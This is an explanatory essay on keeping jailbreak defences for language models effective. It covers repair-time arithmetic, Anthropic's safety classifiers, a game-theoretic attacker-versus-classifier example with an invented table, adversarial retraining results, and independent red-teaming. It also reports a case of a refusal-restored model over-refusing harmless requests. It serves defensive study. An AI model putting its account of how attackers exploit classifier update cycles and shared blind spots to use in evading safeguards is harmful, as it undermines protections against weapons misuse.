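In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks for weapons questions to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak takes 5 days to repair and the next appears 45 days after the repair, a jailbreak is available on one day in ten. If better attackers cut that gap to 15 days, this rises to one day in four, and the developer would have to repair each jailbreak within 1.7 days to return to one in ten. A defence can therefore become less safe without anyone weakening it,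 if attackers find jailbreaks faster and the developer doesn't repair them faster too.

Retraining is rarely the slowest part of fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though deploying it sometimes took days. It expected to handle many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but those that exposed a fundamental weakness could take weeks to months. A single repair that long can dominate the average repair time. If 45 days pass between each repair and the next jailbreak, and each repair takes 30 days, attackers have a working jailbreak 40% of the time.

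The formula leaves out jailbreaks whose finders keep them secret. Anthropic thought someone planning an attack was unlikely to find one well before bounty hunters and others who would report or publish it. That argument depends on these other people searching at least as well as the attacker, so it weakens if attackers obtain a tool like Anvil while the bounty hunters still work by hand.

### Training attacker and defender against each other

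Another way to keep up is to train the attacker and the defence together. The attacker learns to beat the current classifier, the classifier learns to block the new attacks, and the cycle repeats. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, describes the ideal version. If V(a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defence d, the developer looks for the defence that solves

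min over d of max over a of V(a, d),

while keeping the false positive rate below a limit. The maximum is the success rate of the best possible attack, so the solution is the defence with the smallest worst case.

This invented game has two attacks, A and B. Because of the limit on false positives, the developer can tune the classifier against only one at a time.

| Success rate (invented) | Classifier tuned against A | Classifier tuned against B |
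|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 60% |
| Attack B | 50% | 20% |

Suppose an attacker can use attack A or attack B. The developer tunes the classifier against A and measures a 10% success rate, so the attacker switches to B and succeeds 50% of the time. The developer retunes against B and measures 20%, but the attacker returns to A and succeeds 60% of the time. This cycle can continue forever, with the measured rate dropping sharply after every update but no lasting progress. The developer does better by choosing between the two classifiers at random for each request, with equal probability, which holds both attacks to 35%. The attacker cannot raise that rate by switching attacks, and if the attacker uses A three-eighths of the time and B otherwise, the developer cannot lower it by changing how often each classifier is used.

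This guarantee rests on assumptions that real systems rarely meet. The list of possible attacks must be complete, because the 35% would no longer hold if an attack C succeeded 80% of the time against both classifiers. The attacker must get only one try, or at least be unable to keep retrying until the weaker classifier comes up. The guarantee also assumes two players with exactly opposite goals, whereas real attackers have different goals and budgets and may choose another target.

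Nobody can calculate the highest success rate over all possible attacks. The developer trains against the best attack its own attacker has found. That attack's success rate is at most the true maximum, so a low rate after training may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. In Hu and colleagues' Jailbreak-Zero experiment, two rounds of retraining the target cut an untrained attacker's success rate by about a third, but cut the success rate of an attacker retrained along with the target by only about a fifth. Two rounds are too few to show whether the attacker's success rate would keep falling, level off or rise and fall in cycles.

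Skye and Eam tested how well a defence carries over to questions it wasn't developed on. They asked an OpenAI model to restore refusals to a small Google model, Gemma 4 12B, after someone had removed them. The OpenAI model could test its attempts without limit on 338 questions, and Skye and Eam kept 337 others for the end. The main improvement carried over almost completely, with harmful answers on the new questions falling from 470 of 663 gradings to 1. The chosen version had met a limit on wrongful refusals during development, but on the new questions it exceeded that limit, refusing 7.2% of harmless requests when the permitted increase was five percentage points from zero. The excess amounts to only two or three questions and could be chance. The test was also an easy one, because nobody was attacking the model and the new questions came from the same two collections as the old ones.

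Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning is partly similar, because Anthropic used Anvil both to improve the classifiers and to measure the result. The roughly threefold rise in requests was therefore measured against an attacker the developers knew well. Anvil also runs on Claude, and the classifiers Anthropic has described in detail draw on Claude models, so the attacker and the defence may miss the same weaknesses. An attacker built on another company's model might find them.

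A developer can reduce the risk that a classifier becomes vulnerable to old attacks again by training it against all past attackers. To find out whether the classifier also works against new attackers, the developer needs to test it with at least one attacker that was not used in training. US and UK government testers have come close to filling this role, each evaluating several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. When Anthropic trains a new version on what such testers find, their old attacks are no longer an independent test, and the testers have to start their search again.
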